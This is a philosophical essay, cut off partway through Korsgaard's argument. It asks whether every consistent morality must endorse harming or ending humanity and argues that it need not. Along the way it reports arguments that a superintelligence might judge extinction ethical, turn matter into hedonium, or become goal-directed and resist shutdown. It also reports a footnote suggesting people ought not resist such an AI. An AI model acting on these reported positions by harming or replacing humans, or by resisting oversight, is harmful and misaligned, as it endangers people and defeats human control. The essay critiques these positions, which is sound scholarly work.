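# Must a Consistent Morality Endorse Harming Humanity?

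## What does the consistency argument claim, and what would make it succeed?

The consistency argument is the claim that every moral framework free of contradiction must endorse harming humanity or ending it. It usually starts from the suffering that humans cause to one another and to animals, or from the idea that happier or cleverer beings could take humanity's place. On this view, anyone who rejects the conclusion, whatever their moral framework, has failed to follow their own principles through.

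Émile Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, calls the study of what human extinction would mean morally "existential ethics". Until the 19th century, almost nobody in the West thought humanity could go extinct. Most people accepted the Great Chain of Being, which held that creation is eternally complete, and most also accepted a Christian story in which the world's end leads to eternal life. Philosophers have systematically explored the range of positions on extinction only since about 2015. Many of them assume that extinction would be bad or wrong, according to *'Humanity'*, an essay on what that word means in these debates, while others ask whether it would be, and why.

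Written versions of the argument rarely claim that every consistent morality would endorse harming humanity. A forum post, *moral extension risk*, comes close. Its author suggests that a person might count for almost nothing compared with the best minds that could exist, and that this could hold "under any sane moral framework" which gives weight to sentient non-humans. But this claim is only about ranking, and the author expressly declines to call it a deeper moral truth. The author worries that an AI might learn such a ranking from human-made data.

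### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the universal version runs like this:

1. Every moral framework counts some things as bad.
2. Humans cause a great deal of what it counts as bad, or stand in the way of something much better.
3. A consistent framework follows its principles wherever they lead.
4. So every consistent framework endorses harming humanity, or ending it.

As it stands, the argument's conclusion does not follow, because someone can think a thing is bad without thinking that its cause should be removed by any means that works. For example, a city council can consistently count road deaths as bad and still refuse to kill dangerous drivers.

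To succeed, the consistency argument needs three premises that consistency alone does not provide. The first is a normative principle that fixes what is bad and how much it weighs. The second is an empirical claim about what humans do or prevent. The third is a rule that permits or requires someone to harm people so that there will be less of the bad thing. Logic does not settle how suffering weighs against happiness, and only observation can establish how much suffering humans cause. The rule allowing harm is a separate ethical claim, and many people who agree about what is bad reject it.

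A thought experiment in IEET's *When Mass Suicide Might be Morally Right* contains all three parts of the argument. An AI takes so much pleasure in torturing and killing humans that stopping it would destroy more happiness than humanity's survival would save. On this reasoning, the most ethical course is to let the AI continue. The principle is to maximise the happiness of sentient life. The empirical premise is a stipulation about how much pleasure the AI feels. The licence is part of the principle, because for a utilitarian the act that produces the most wellbeing is right, regardless of who dies. IEET states the utilitarian assumption openly, and without it the story gives no reason to let the AI continue.

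Other cases for extinction use quite different inputs. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) imagines people who want humanity destroyed to avenge past evils, to give AI a fresh start, or to end a cycle of unhappiness (and some who simply enjoy the power). *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong* includes ecological damage and retribution among its grounds. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) describes a position it calls "Let the Smarter Beings Win", on which replacement by more advanced sentient beings would be good overall. Written out, each needs something in every column:

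| Ground | Normative principle | Empirical premise | Licence for the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering | Suffering is bad, and happiness does not make up for it | Human lives contain a great deal of it and will go on doing so | One may end lives to end the suffering in them |
| Retribution | Wrongdoers deserve punishment | Humans carried out the Holocaust, slavery and the World Wars | A whole species may pay for what some members did |
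| Ecology | Damage to ecosystems is bad in itself | Humans do the damage and will not stop | The species should disappear so that the damage stops |
| Replacement | A world of more advanced minds is better | Humans stand in the way of such a world | Gains to new beings can justify the loss of existing ones |

No sensible person disputes that humans have committed atrocities, and many people accept that wrongdoers deserve punishment. But the retributive case for harming humanity still depends on punishing infants, and the victims of those atrocities, for what others did. A retributivist may also think it good that the guilty suffer, which conflicts with the view that all suffering is bad. Consistency cannot require someone to hold both views.

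The remedies don't match either. The ecological argument in *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong* is that humans must let their species die out, which is much less than killing anyone. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement asks people to stop having children and opposes any method that would cause suffering or shorten lives.

### Every, some and most

Let F stand for a moral framework, C(F) for "F is consistent", and H(F) for "F, together with the facts, endorses harming humanity". The consistency argument needs the universal claim:

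∀F (C(F) → H(F)), or "every consistent framework endorses it".

A much weaker claim is that at least one does:

∃F (C(F) ∧ H(F)), or "some consistent framework endorses it".

Dan Hendrycks makes a claim of this weaker kind in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), where he warns that total utilitarianism could recommend replacing humans with AIs. He may well be right, but a claim about one moral theory doesn't support the claim that every consistent morality endorses harming humanity.

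A claim about "most" frameworks is different again, because it requires a way of counting them. There are infinitely many possible frameworks, so "most" has no meaning until somebody assigns them weights, for example by how many people hold each one or how likely a given process is to produce it. Someone who rejects the claim about "every" framework could still worry that the claim about "most" is true.

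A single counterexample refutes the claim that every consistent morality must endorse harming humanity. Suppose a framework has one rule, "never inflict harm on a human being", and permits everything else. It is consistent, since an agent can always comply by refraining. It also meets the argument's opening premises, because it counts harming people as bad and humans harm one another constantly. Yet it forbids harming humanity, because the rule limits what each agent may do and sets no target for the total amount of harm in the world. Philosophers call such a limit a side constraint, meaning that it holds even when breaking it would lead to better results.

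*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) gives a less artificial pair of examples. A very powerful utilitarian AI might conclude that humans take up too much space and energy, and that replacing them would be the most efficient way to increase pleasure. An AI that followed Kant's ethics, treating every being with the capacity to reason as an end and never as a means, would have a duty not to kill humans. It would not necessarily care whether they flourished, but it is still a counterexample to the claim that a consistent agent must turn on humanity.

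A defender could reply that the one-rule framework is too crude to count as a morality, or that it is irrational to ignore how much harm one could prevent. Either reply may be right, but each adds a condition beyond freedom from contradiction, and that condition needs its own defence.

A moral framework could consist of the single judgement "it is wrong to harm humanity". If every consistent framework endorsed harming humanity, this one would have to be inconsistent, so its judgement would have to contradict itself or the facts. It does neither. "Humans cause enormous suffering" and "it is wrong to harm humanity" can both be true, however great the suffering.

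### Four meanings of "consistent"

Part of the argument's appeal comes from a word with several meanings, some a good deal more demanding than others.

Freedom from contradiction is the least demanding kind of consistency. A set of claims has it when all of them could be true together. "Always keep a promise" and "always save a life when you can" conflict when keeping a promised appointment would mean letting a stranger die. Someone who held both principles without exceptions would have to call breaking the appointment both forbidden and required. If a person's principles and the facts together entail that humanity should end, the person cannot consistently keep all the principles and deny the conclusion, but dropping a principle restores consistency just as well as accepting the conclusion does.

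Preference coherence concerns what an agent wants. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should prefer tea to water; the name for this condition is transitivity. An agent who satisfies it, along with a few similar conditions, behaves as if maximising expected utility, where utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, describe the calculation. For each possible choice *a*, the agent multiplies the utility *U* of every outcome *o* by its probability and adds up the results:

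EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* given *a*) × U(*o*)

The rational choice is the one with the highest total. Müller and Cannon point out that this is a standard for how people should decide, and that people often fall short of it.

Universalizability is the requirement to judge cases alike unless they differ in some relevant general feature. "I may keep this money because nobody else has a claim to it" meets this requirement if the speaker would say the same of anyone in that position, but "I may keep it because I am me" does not. The requirement doesn't specify which features are relevant, and the argument depends heavily on whether species, intelligence or the capacity to suffer is among them.

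Reflective equilibrium is the state a person reaches by adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. Suppose someone believes that the right act is always the one that produces the most happiness, but also judges that killing everybody to make room for happier beings would be monstrous. To resolve the conflict, she can revise the principle or give up the judgement, and then she has to check the change against her other beliefs. Two careful people who begin with different judgements may well reach different equilibria.

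### Going extinct and being extinct

"Ending humanity" also conflates going extinct, the process by which humanity ends, with being extinct, the later state in which no humans exist. Torres illustrates the difference by asking two people whether extinction through a pandemic would be bad. Both say yes, but one is thinking only of the suffering and the roughly 8 billion lives cut short, while the other is also thinking of everyone who would now never be born. Carl Sagan estimated that number at 500 trillion if humanity lasts another 10 million years, more than 60,000 for each person alive today.

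In a well-known test case from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the larger moral difference is between peace and the war with survivors. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far larger, because only the war without survivors removes all future people, and with them all future value.

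Torres sorts views about human extinction by how they value the state of being extinct. On equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the process that brings it about, so it would not be bad at all if everyone freely chose to have no children. On further-loss views, which include Parfit's, being extinct is an additional loss, perhaps the greatest one. On pro-extinctionist views, being extinct is better than continuing to exist. Torres finds pro-extinctionism among philosophical pessimists, radical environmentalists, and technologists who would like artificial beings to replace *Homo sapiens*.

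The consistency argument needs more than pro-extinctionism, the view that a world without humans would be better. That view does not imply that anyone may harm humans to bring such a world about, and most pro-extinctionists deny that anyone may. David Benatar, for example, accepts extinction only if it comes about because people stop having children.

The word "humanity" is also ambiguous. Some futurists use it to mean our species and any successors it may have, including non-biological ones. By that definition, *Homo sapiens* could vanish without humanity going extinct, as long as suitable successors took over. Two people can therefore agree that humanity must survive but disagree about whether such a replacement would be good.

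### A moral superintelligence

Some philosophers have touched on this question while writing about the dangers of AI. Müller and Cannon examine the argument that a superintelligence, a system far beyond humans in virtually every intellectual domain, might wipe humanity out. That argument relies on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. They remark that an ethical superintelligence would pose no such risk unless ending the human species is the most ethical course, in which case "risk" is probably the wrong word. They later add that there are some arguments for extinction as the ethically best solution, for instance in an evolutionary framework, and that a superintelligence might be persuaded by them, perhaps without harming any humans. They do not develop those arguments, and they say they do not wish to advocate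 the position.

In a footnote to *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung writes that a morally adequate superintelligence might cause humanity's extinction if that extinction were morally good, and that in that case people probably ought not to resist. The conclusion about resistance needs a further premise, because one can grant that a world without humans would be better and still hold that people who face death may defend themselves.

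Both asides depend on a condition that neither specifies. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that whether a moral superintelligence would spare humanity depends on what objective morality, if there is one, implies about extinction. In his example, taken from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the condition is that hedonistic utilitarianism is the true morality. The AI would then have strong moral reasons to turn matter into hedonium, the arrangement that yields the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so humans would die.

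*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) treats a gap between human ethics and a superintelligence's own ethics as inevitable, and asks what people should do about it. If the consistency argument were sound, the conditions introduced by "if" in Dung's footnote and "unless" in Müller and Cannon's remark would hold. Any AI that reasoned consistently about morality would come to favour harming humanity, and developers would increase the danger by making a system more scrupulous.

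## Do consistent preferences have to favour any particular outcome?

Consistent preferences don't have to favour any particular outcome. The usual conditions for coherence restrict how an agent's preferences fit together, but not what it prefers. An agent can meet all of them whether it wants humanity to flourish or to disappear.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the standard conditions in 1944. They concern preferences between lotteries, which yield outcomes with known probabilities. (A guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery with one prize.) X ≽ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y means that the agent strictly prefers X to Y. The lottery *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z yields X with probability *p* and Z otherwise.

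| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two lotteries | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X |
| Transitivity | An agent who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |
| Continuity | No outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it settles a choice | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z ≻ Y ≻ *q*X + (1 − *q*)Z for some *p* and *q* strictly between 0 and 1 |
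| Independence | Mixing the same third prospect into both options leaves the preference between them unchanged | If X ≻ Y, then *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z ≻ *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z for every Z and every *p* strictly between 0 and 1 |

Continuity seems wrong to some people because they would refuse any gamble that risked their life for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that they would presumably cross a road to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, even though doing so carries a small chance of death.

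Independence has a famous counterexample from the economist Maurice Allais. Suppose one ticket is drawn from 100. Many people would rather have $2,400 for certain than a draw in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. But many of them also prefer a draw in which only 33 tickets pay, at $2,500 each, to one in which only 34 pay, at $2,400 each. The two choices differ only in the other 66 tickets, which pay $2,400 in the first choice and nothing in the second, whichever option a person picks. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers the certain $2,400 to prefer the 34 tickets too. Whether people who don't are irrational is still disputed.

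Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from its scale and zero point. If *u* fits the agent's preferences, then so does *a* × *u* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. The numbers summarise what the agent prefers and don't measure happiness or moral worth.

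### Turning a coherent agent upside down

Take any agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms, and build a second agent that reverses every one of them. Write X ≽* Y for the new agent's preferences, so that X ≽* Y holds exactly when Y ≽ X. The new agent satisfies the axioms too:

- Completeness: the original agent can compare any two lotteries, so the reversed agent can as well.
- Transitivity: if X ≽* Y and Y ≽* Z, then Z ≽ Y and Y ≽ X. The original agent is transitive, so Z ≽ X, which means X ≽* Z.
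- Continuity: if X ≻* Y ≻* Z, then Z ≻ Y ≻ X. The original agent ranks some mixture of X and Z above Y and some other mixture below it. The reversed agent ranks the same two mixtures the other way round, so it also has one on each side of Y.
- Independence: if X ≻* Y, then Y ≻ X, so the original agent prefers *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z to *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z. The reversed agent has the opposite preference, as the axiom requires.

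A shorter proof of the same result uses utility functions. Multiplying *u* by −1 negates the expected utility of every lottery, which reverses the ranking. The representation theorem allows *u* to be rescaled to *au* + *b* only when *a* is positive, so −*u* describes an agent with different preferences, not the same agent on a new scale.

For every coherent agent that favours human extinction, then, there is a coherent agent that opposes it. Here are two of them:

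| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity flourishes | 1 | 0 |
| Humanity is replaced | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| No one exists | 0 | 1 |

Suppose both agents are offered a lottery with a 40% chance that humanity flourishes and a 60% chance that no one exists. Its expected utility is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4 for agent A and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for agent B. These equal the utilities they assign to replacement, so each is indifferent between the lottery and replacement. If the chance of flourishing rises to 50%, the lottery's expected utility is 0.5 for both, so agent A prefers the lottery and agent B prefers replacement. The two agents are indifferent between the same options, but whenever one has a strict preference, the other has the opposite one.

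People who defend coherence as an ideal accept that it doesn't require favouring any particular outcome. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that violating the axioms is self-defeating, but grants that there are at least six consistent orderings of pizza toppings and that logic alone cannot show that pineapple is better than mushroom. Three possible fates for humanity (flourishing, replacement and extinction) also have six strict orderings, and each fate comes first in two of them.

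We also can't add up the two agents' utilities to find out whose preference is stronger, because the same numbers could describe someone whose outcomes range from torment to bliss or someone whose outcomes range from bad to slightly less bad. John Harsanyi's theorem, which derives a sum of different people's utilities, needs assumptions beyond these axioms.

### Rules instead of rankings

Many moral codes consist of rules and don't rank outcomes. Such a code is consistent if, in every situation, at least one available act breaks none of its rules. A code whose only rule is "kill no human" meets this test wherever the agent has the option of doing nothing, as long as letting someone die doesn't count as killing. The hard cases are those where the agent doesn't have that option, as when a driver's brakes have failed and she will hit somebody whichever way she steers. A code whose only rule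 is "kill someone whenever you can" also meets the test, so a code of rules can, too, be reversed and stay consistent.

However, an absolute ban on killing conflicts with the continuity axiom. Suppose an agent prefers a trip to the shops to staying at home, and prefers staying at home to killing someone. Continuity requires the agent to accept the trip if the chance of a fatal accident is small enough. An agent who treats killing as infinitely worse than inconvenience would have to stay at home and refuse almost everything else too, because nearly every act has a tiny chance of killing an innocent person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this may only show that such theories need development, since any mature ethical theory has to explain how to act under risk.

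One repair makes killing extremely bad instead of infinitely bad. Suppose the trip is worth 1, staying at home 0, and killing someone −1,000,000. The agent will then go out if the chance of killing someone is below about one in a million. This agent satisfies continuity, and it may still refuse to kill one person to stop someone else from killing five, because "I killed someone" and "someone else killed" can count as different outcomes with different utilities. Another repair keeps the ban absolute but applies it only to acts that the agent knows will kill. This code may violate the axioms and have no utility function, but it is logically consistent and does not recommend harming humanity.

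### Money pumps

The usual defence of the axioms is that people who break them can lose money, or something else they value, for nothing. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a professor in 1955 choosing between three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each step up in prestige is worth giving up $500, but prefers assistant to full, because the extra $1,000 matters more than the prestige.

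The professor starts with the full professorship and pays the dean $20 to swap it for the assistant post, another $20 to swap that for the associate post, and another $20 to get the full professorship back. The professor now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can offer the same trades again.

Nobody can do this to agent A or agent B. We can assume that both like money and that agent B reverses only agent A's ranking of humanity's fates, since an exact reversal would also make it dislike money. An agent that maximises expected utility pays for a trade only when it prefers the result, payment included. Each such trade raises its expected utility, so a series of them can never return it to where it began with less money. Agent B would pay to move from flourishing to replacement, pay again to move to an empty world, and then stop. Agent A would pay to make the same moves in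 reverse.

A professor who knew the dean's plan could escape by refusing one of the swaps, so Gustafsson changes the offers. The dean begins by asking for $20 to let the professor keep the full professorship. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer the associate post, and if the professor refuses that, the assistant post. The professor knows that at the last offer, they would prefer the assistant post to the full professorship. At the offer before it, they would therefore be choosing between associate and assistant, and would take associate. So the choice at the start is between becoming an associate and paying $20 to remain a full professor. The professor pays, although refusing all three offers would have kept the post for free.

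This version works against people with foresight, but it relies on substantial premises. One is that rational agents never knowingly pay for what they could have kept for free. Another is that preferences are irrational if they would lead to such a payment in even one possible situation, however unlikely. Gustafsson also assumes that only the options still open should matter at each choice, not those turned down earlier. For continuity, he finds only something close to a money pump.

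### Are there coherence theorems?

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) reviews the results cited as "coherence theorems" and finds none that prove what writers on AI safety have often claimed, that any agent who can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem contains nothing about exploitation or dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that a bettor can be certain to lose on a set of bets, but they constrain only the bettor's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

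The weakest assumption is completeness, which says that a person must either prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Suppose someone can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. She may well still prefer neither, in which case she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, where she has no preference but isn't indifferent either. Someone could have a gap like this between a future where humanity flourishes and one where wiser beings replace it, and making one of those futures slightly better needn't make her prefer it.

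A gap in someone's preferences can lead her to lose money, but nothing in her preferences forces her to. If she starts with the egg, she may swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, because losing a dollar isn't enough to make her prefer the album. She would then have lost a dollar for nothing. Thornley proposes that such agents never choose an option they strictly disprefer to one they turned down earlier. If she follows this policy, she keeps the album after the first swap and loses nothing. As long as her strict preferences are transitive and she knows the offers in advance, the policy never makes her act against any of her preferences.

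Gustafsson could object that her policy depends on what she turned down earlier, which he thinks should be irrelevant. This objection seems weak, because the policy only guides choices her preferences leave open, and it saves her a dollar. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms all assume completeness, so those arguments don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences either.

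Even if Gustafsson is right that rationality requires the axioms, agents A and B both satisfy them. If Thornley is right, agents can hold an even wider range of preferences without being exploitable, including those of a person who never ranks humanity against its successors.

### Coherence and having goals

A related argument holds that advanced AIs will be coherent, that coherent agents pursue goals, and that agents with goals tend to gather resources and resist being switched off. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah disputed the claim that coherent agents pursue goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his reasoning as follows: any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't make an agent goal-directed.

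One of Shah's examples is a robot that only twitches. If each twitch has utility 1 at the moment it happens and anything else the robot might have done has utility 0, the robot maximises utility perfectly. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the general point that any history of behaviour is compatible with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above every other. Coherence is therefore as compatible with an AI looking after humans for a thousand years as it is with an AI killing them.

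The trick depends on letting outcomes include every detail of what happened. A professor who traded in circles with the dean could then say that he valued that exact sequence of trades. Gustafsson blocks this by treating two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. That restriction is sensible, but it rests on a judgement about what people may reasonably care about, which goes beyond consistency.

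*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also defends a connection, which she describes as a pressure on agents rather than a logical guarantee. She may be right, since a training process that rewards results would penalise an AI that kept returning to where it started. This pressure would make an AI better at pursuing a goal, but it would not determine whether the goal was agent A's or agent B's.

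### Why care about consistency at all?

Moral realists, who believe in moral facts, have a simple reason to avoid contradictory moral beliefs. Facts can't contradict one another, so if two moral beliefs conflict, at least one is false. Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts, so they can't give this reason. In *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?*, Joe Carlsmith asks why an anti-realist shouldn't simply do whatever seems right in each case. Some of his realist friends say they would do more or less that if they stopped believing in moral truth.

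Carlsmith thinks they are mistaken about outright contradiction. Nobody can both buy a suit and not buy it, or always give everyone equal consideration while being especially helpful to friends. This is true whatever a person believes about ethics and however little she cares about being consistent.

People can, however, have intransitive preferences and act on them. Suppose someone prefers a flourishing humanity to its replacement out of loyalty, prefers replacement to an empty world because minds are valuable, and prefers an empty world to a flourishing humanity because of what humans do to animals. Her preferences form a cycle, which she can break by giving up any one of them. If she gives up the preference based on animals, she ranks flourishing first. If she gives up the one based on loyalty, she ranks replacement first, and if she gives up the one based on the value of minds, she ranks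 an empty world first. Transitivity requires her to change something, but any of these three changes satisfies it.

It's also unclear why she should make the repair. She might like having tidy preferences, but tidiness is only one of the things she cares about, and Carlsmith doubts that it should outweigh suffering, death and joy. She might want to avoid money pumps, but Carlsmith likes this argument less than he used to, because real money pumps seem rare and she might gain more from practising public speaking than from making her preferences consistent. Repair would also mean giving up a preference she really holds. If this is right, it also weakens the prediction that AIs will make themselves coherent to gain power, though Carlsmith expects the strongest case for that prediction to come from outside forces such as training and commercial incentives.

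He does think there are strong arguments for transitivity that don't involve money. Suppose someone prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. She can choose between two coin tosses, one for apples or pears and the other for oranges or grapes. She prefers apples to oranges and pears to grapes, so she should choose the first toss. But she also prefers grapes to apples and oranges to pears, so she should choose the second. Comparing the prizes in pairs looks entirely reasonable, but here it leads to contradictory conclusions.

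David Hume asked even less of reason. In "Of the influencing motives of the will", a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he wrote that one could prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger" without going against reason. People often quote the line alone, which makes it sound like indifference to the world. In the next sentence, Hume makes the same claim about extreme selflessness, where someone chooses his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest unease.

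Hume was arguing against the idea that virtue consists in reason subduing passion, which Mattey, in *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, traces back at least to Plato's *Republic*. On Hume's account, reason discovers facts and connects causes with effects, but it doesn't move people to act unless they already care about something. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt, and the arithmetic alone wouldn't move him to act. A passion also doesn't represent anything, so it can't be true or false as a belief can. Hume thought a passion could be called unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or if it leads someone to choose means that won't achieve the end. Even then, he thought, the fault lies in the judgement and not in the passion.

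Agent B could fail Hume's test if it wanted humanity gone only because it falsely believed that every human life was miserable. Correcting the belief would remove the desire. If it simply preferred an empty world, there would be no mistake for reason, as Hume understood it, to correct. Hume didn't think people are usually like this. He listed benevolence and kindness to children among the instincts "originally implanted in our natures", and wrote that they are calm enough for people to mistake them for reason. His argument assumes that reason can only discover facts and means, and philosophers who give it a larger role reject that assumption.

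## Can a richer idea of rationality rule out coherent but evil values?

Some philosophers think that reason does more than Hume allowed, and that a person with thoroughly evil aims has made a mistake in reasoning. If they are right, an agent who wants humanity gone could be irrational even though its preferences satisfy every axiom of decision theory. Philosophers still disagree about whether any argument shows this. But the best-known arguments conclude that people must respect one another, so they don't support the claim that consistency requires harming humanity.

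In *Morality as consistency in living*, the philosopher Gibbard (1999) imagined an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, an example that comes up repeatedly in this debate. This Caligula's goal is to make other people suffer as much as possible. He gets his facts right, never contradicts himself and chooses effective means to his goal. He knows exactly how much his victims suffer, and their suffering is his reason for harming them.

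The other is Derek Parfit's man with "Future Tuesday indifference". He cares about his own pleasure and pain in the usual way, except that he doesn't care what he will feel on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain next Wednesday, although he knows the agony will be his and will hurt as much as on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, even though it contains no contradiction.

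If the Tuesday man is irrational, it is because he treats two equally painful days differently for no good reason. Caligula needn't do this, since he could want everyone to suffer equally, every day. A ban on arbitrary distinctions might therefore rule out the Tuesday man's preferences but not Caligula's.

### Values all the way down

The philosopher Sharon Street accepts that people like these might be making no mistake. On her view, which she calls Humean constructivism, things are valuable only because someone values them. *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif, 2025) explains this with one of Street's examples, in which one simple organism values only its own survival and another values only its own death. Both come across a poisonous plant. The first has a reason to leave the plant alone, even if it doesn't know about the poison, and the second has a reason to eat it. Neither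 is wrong to value what it does, because neither has any other values that could count against it.

A creature with several values can also go wrong about the values themselves. Suppose someone wants a long and healthy life and also badly wants a bowl of chili, which contains nuts that she is allergic to. Most of what she cares about depends on staying alive, so by her own standards she should leave the chili. Street's general account of reasons runs like this:

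X is a reason for A to do Y if and only if the judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny by the standards of A's other value judgements, given the facts.

The rules of this scrutiny mustn't themselves be moral rules, or some values would be correct whatever anyone thought. Street's solution is that these rules are part of what it means to value something. Suppose Joe says that he absolutely must be home by midnight and knows that only the last train will get him there, but sees no reason at all to catch it. In Street's view, Joe hasn't judged that he must be home by midnight, just as someone without children isn't a parent, so he isn't breaking a rule that he ought to follow.

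Caligula passes all of these tests. He takes the necessary means to his ends, he has no false beliefs, and none of his other values count against cruelty, so he has most reason to torture people. But people who care about his victims still have excellent reasons to lock him up, and on Street's view those reasons come from their values, just as his reasons come from his.

### Is the Tuesday man really so reasonable?

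Street defends the Tuesday man by asking what his Tuesdays are like. He might start caring about his pain again once Tuesday begins. His choices would then conflict, because on Monday he would book an agonising operation for the next day, and on Tuesday he would try to cancel it. Or he might not mind pain on Tuesdays even while he is feeling it. Street calls this second man Indy. His constitution detaches him from pain once a week, rather like a monk who stays calm while touching hot coals. Indy seems odd but not irrational, because he hardly suffers on Tuesdays.

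In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Richard Chappell objects that Indy isn't the man Parfit described. Locked in a dungeon with no calendar, Indy could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. He cares about how pain affects him, and the day matters only because it changes that.

To separate the two, Chappell offers Indy a choice between a machine giving him intense suffering on Tuesday or moderate suffering on Wednesday. The machine's operators will make sure he really suffers on Tuesday despite his usual calm, if necessary by convincing him that it is Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he looks just as irrational as Parfit's man.

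Chappell is right that Street made the case too easy. His conclusion still depends on how the choice strikes us, and Street could reply that choosing Tuesday is bizarre but not a mistake. Even if Chappell's argument succeeds, it shows only that everyone has a reason to avoid their own agony, whatever day it falls on. Caligula can accept this, since he already avoids his own agony.

### Criticisms of Street

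Greif argues that Street's rules are too minimal to settle ordinary questions. Joe, now a smoker, values both his health and his cigarettes. If he starts from his health, he should give up smoking, but if he starts from his enjoyment of smoking, he should give up on a long life. Street answers that he should start from the value he holds more strongly. Greif replies that if Joe started from the weaker one, he would still be valuing things, only badly, so Street's rule can't be part of what valuing means. Street must therefore either add an assumption about how people ought to reason or accept that there is no fact about what Joe should do.

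*Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* raises a related problem. Someone at a café judges that she ought to have the soup rather than the salad, and also that she ought to have the salad rather than the soup. For Street, judgements that conflict this directly aren't genuine, which leaves her with no reason to choose either dish, although both are tasty, filling and cheap. These objections damage Street's theory, but they damage the consistency argument more, because it is hard to see how coherence could settle whether humanity should exist if it can't settle what someone should have for lunch.

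Greif's other main objection is to the relativism of Street's view. If Street is right, Caligula's conduct is right for Caligula, and there is no single answer for everyone to whether torturing children for fun is wrong. The objection also applies to regret. A man might have joined the Ku Klux Klan with no false beliefs about the people he hated and no other values strong enough to outweigh his racism. On Street's view, he had no decisive reason to stay out, so he can't be correct when he later thinks he should have.

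Carlsmith has a similar worry about people who say that moral truth is whatever they would conclude at the end of their reflections. On this view, if their reflections ended in "maximize bricks!", maximising bricks would be right. Hussain, in *A Problem for Ambitious Metanormative Constructivism* (2012), traces another version to Bertrand Russell's objection to the idea that truth is just coherence. Someone could build a coherent set of beliefs around the false claim that Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder. Hussain finds it hard to tell whether the objection is fatal to constructivism.

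Some philosophers defend Street. Maclure (2020), in *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value*, adds that moral norms grow out of long histories of argument and protest, so no single person can cancel the judgement that child abuse is unconscionable. Barros (2019), in *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, uses recent work on language and disagreement to argue that constructivists can deal with Caligula. These replies may explain how the rest of us can condemn him, but they don't show that he has contradicted himself. Rejecting Street's theory doesn't show this either, since someone can think that Caligula is terribly wrong, by standards that apply to everyone, and also think that he is consistent.

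### From my humanity to yours

Christine Korsgaard, whose lectures prompted Gibbard's example, thinks that Caligula has failed to follow through on something he is already committed to. Her argument, which she takes largely from Kant, has six steps:

1. Humans can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act.
2. To act on the desire, a person has to endorse it as a reason.
3. What she endorses depends on how she sees herself, for example as a friend, a citizen or a doctor.
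4. She could give up any one of these roles, but she can't give up the need for some such picture of herself, because that need comes from being human.
5. So if she treats anything at all as a reason, she must value her own humanity, which is the source of her reasons.
6. Other people's humanity is the source of their reasons in the same way, so she must value their humanity too.

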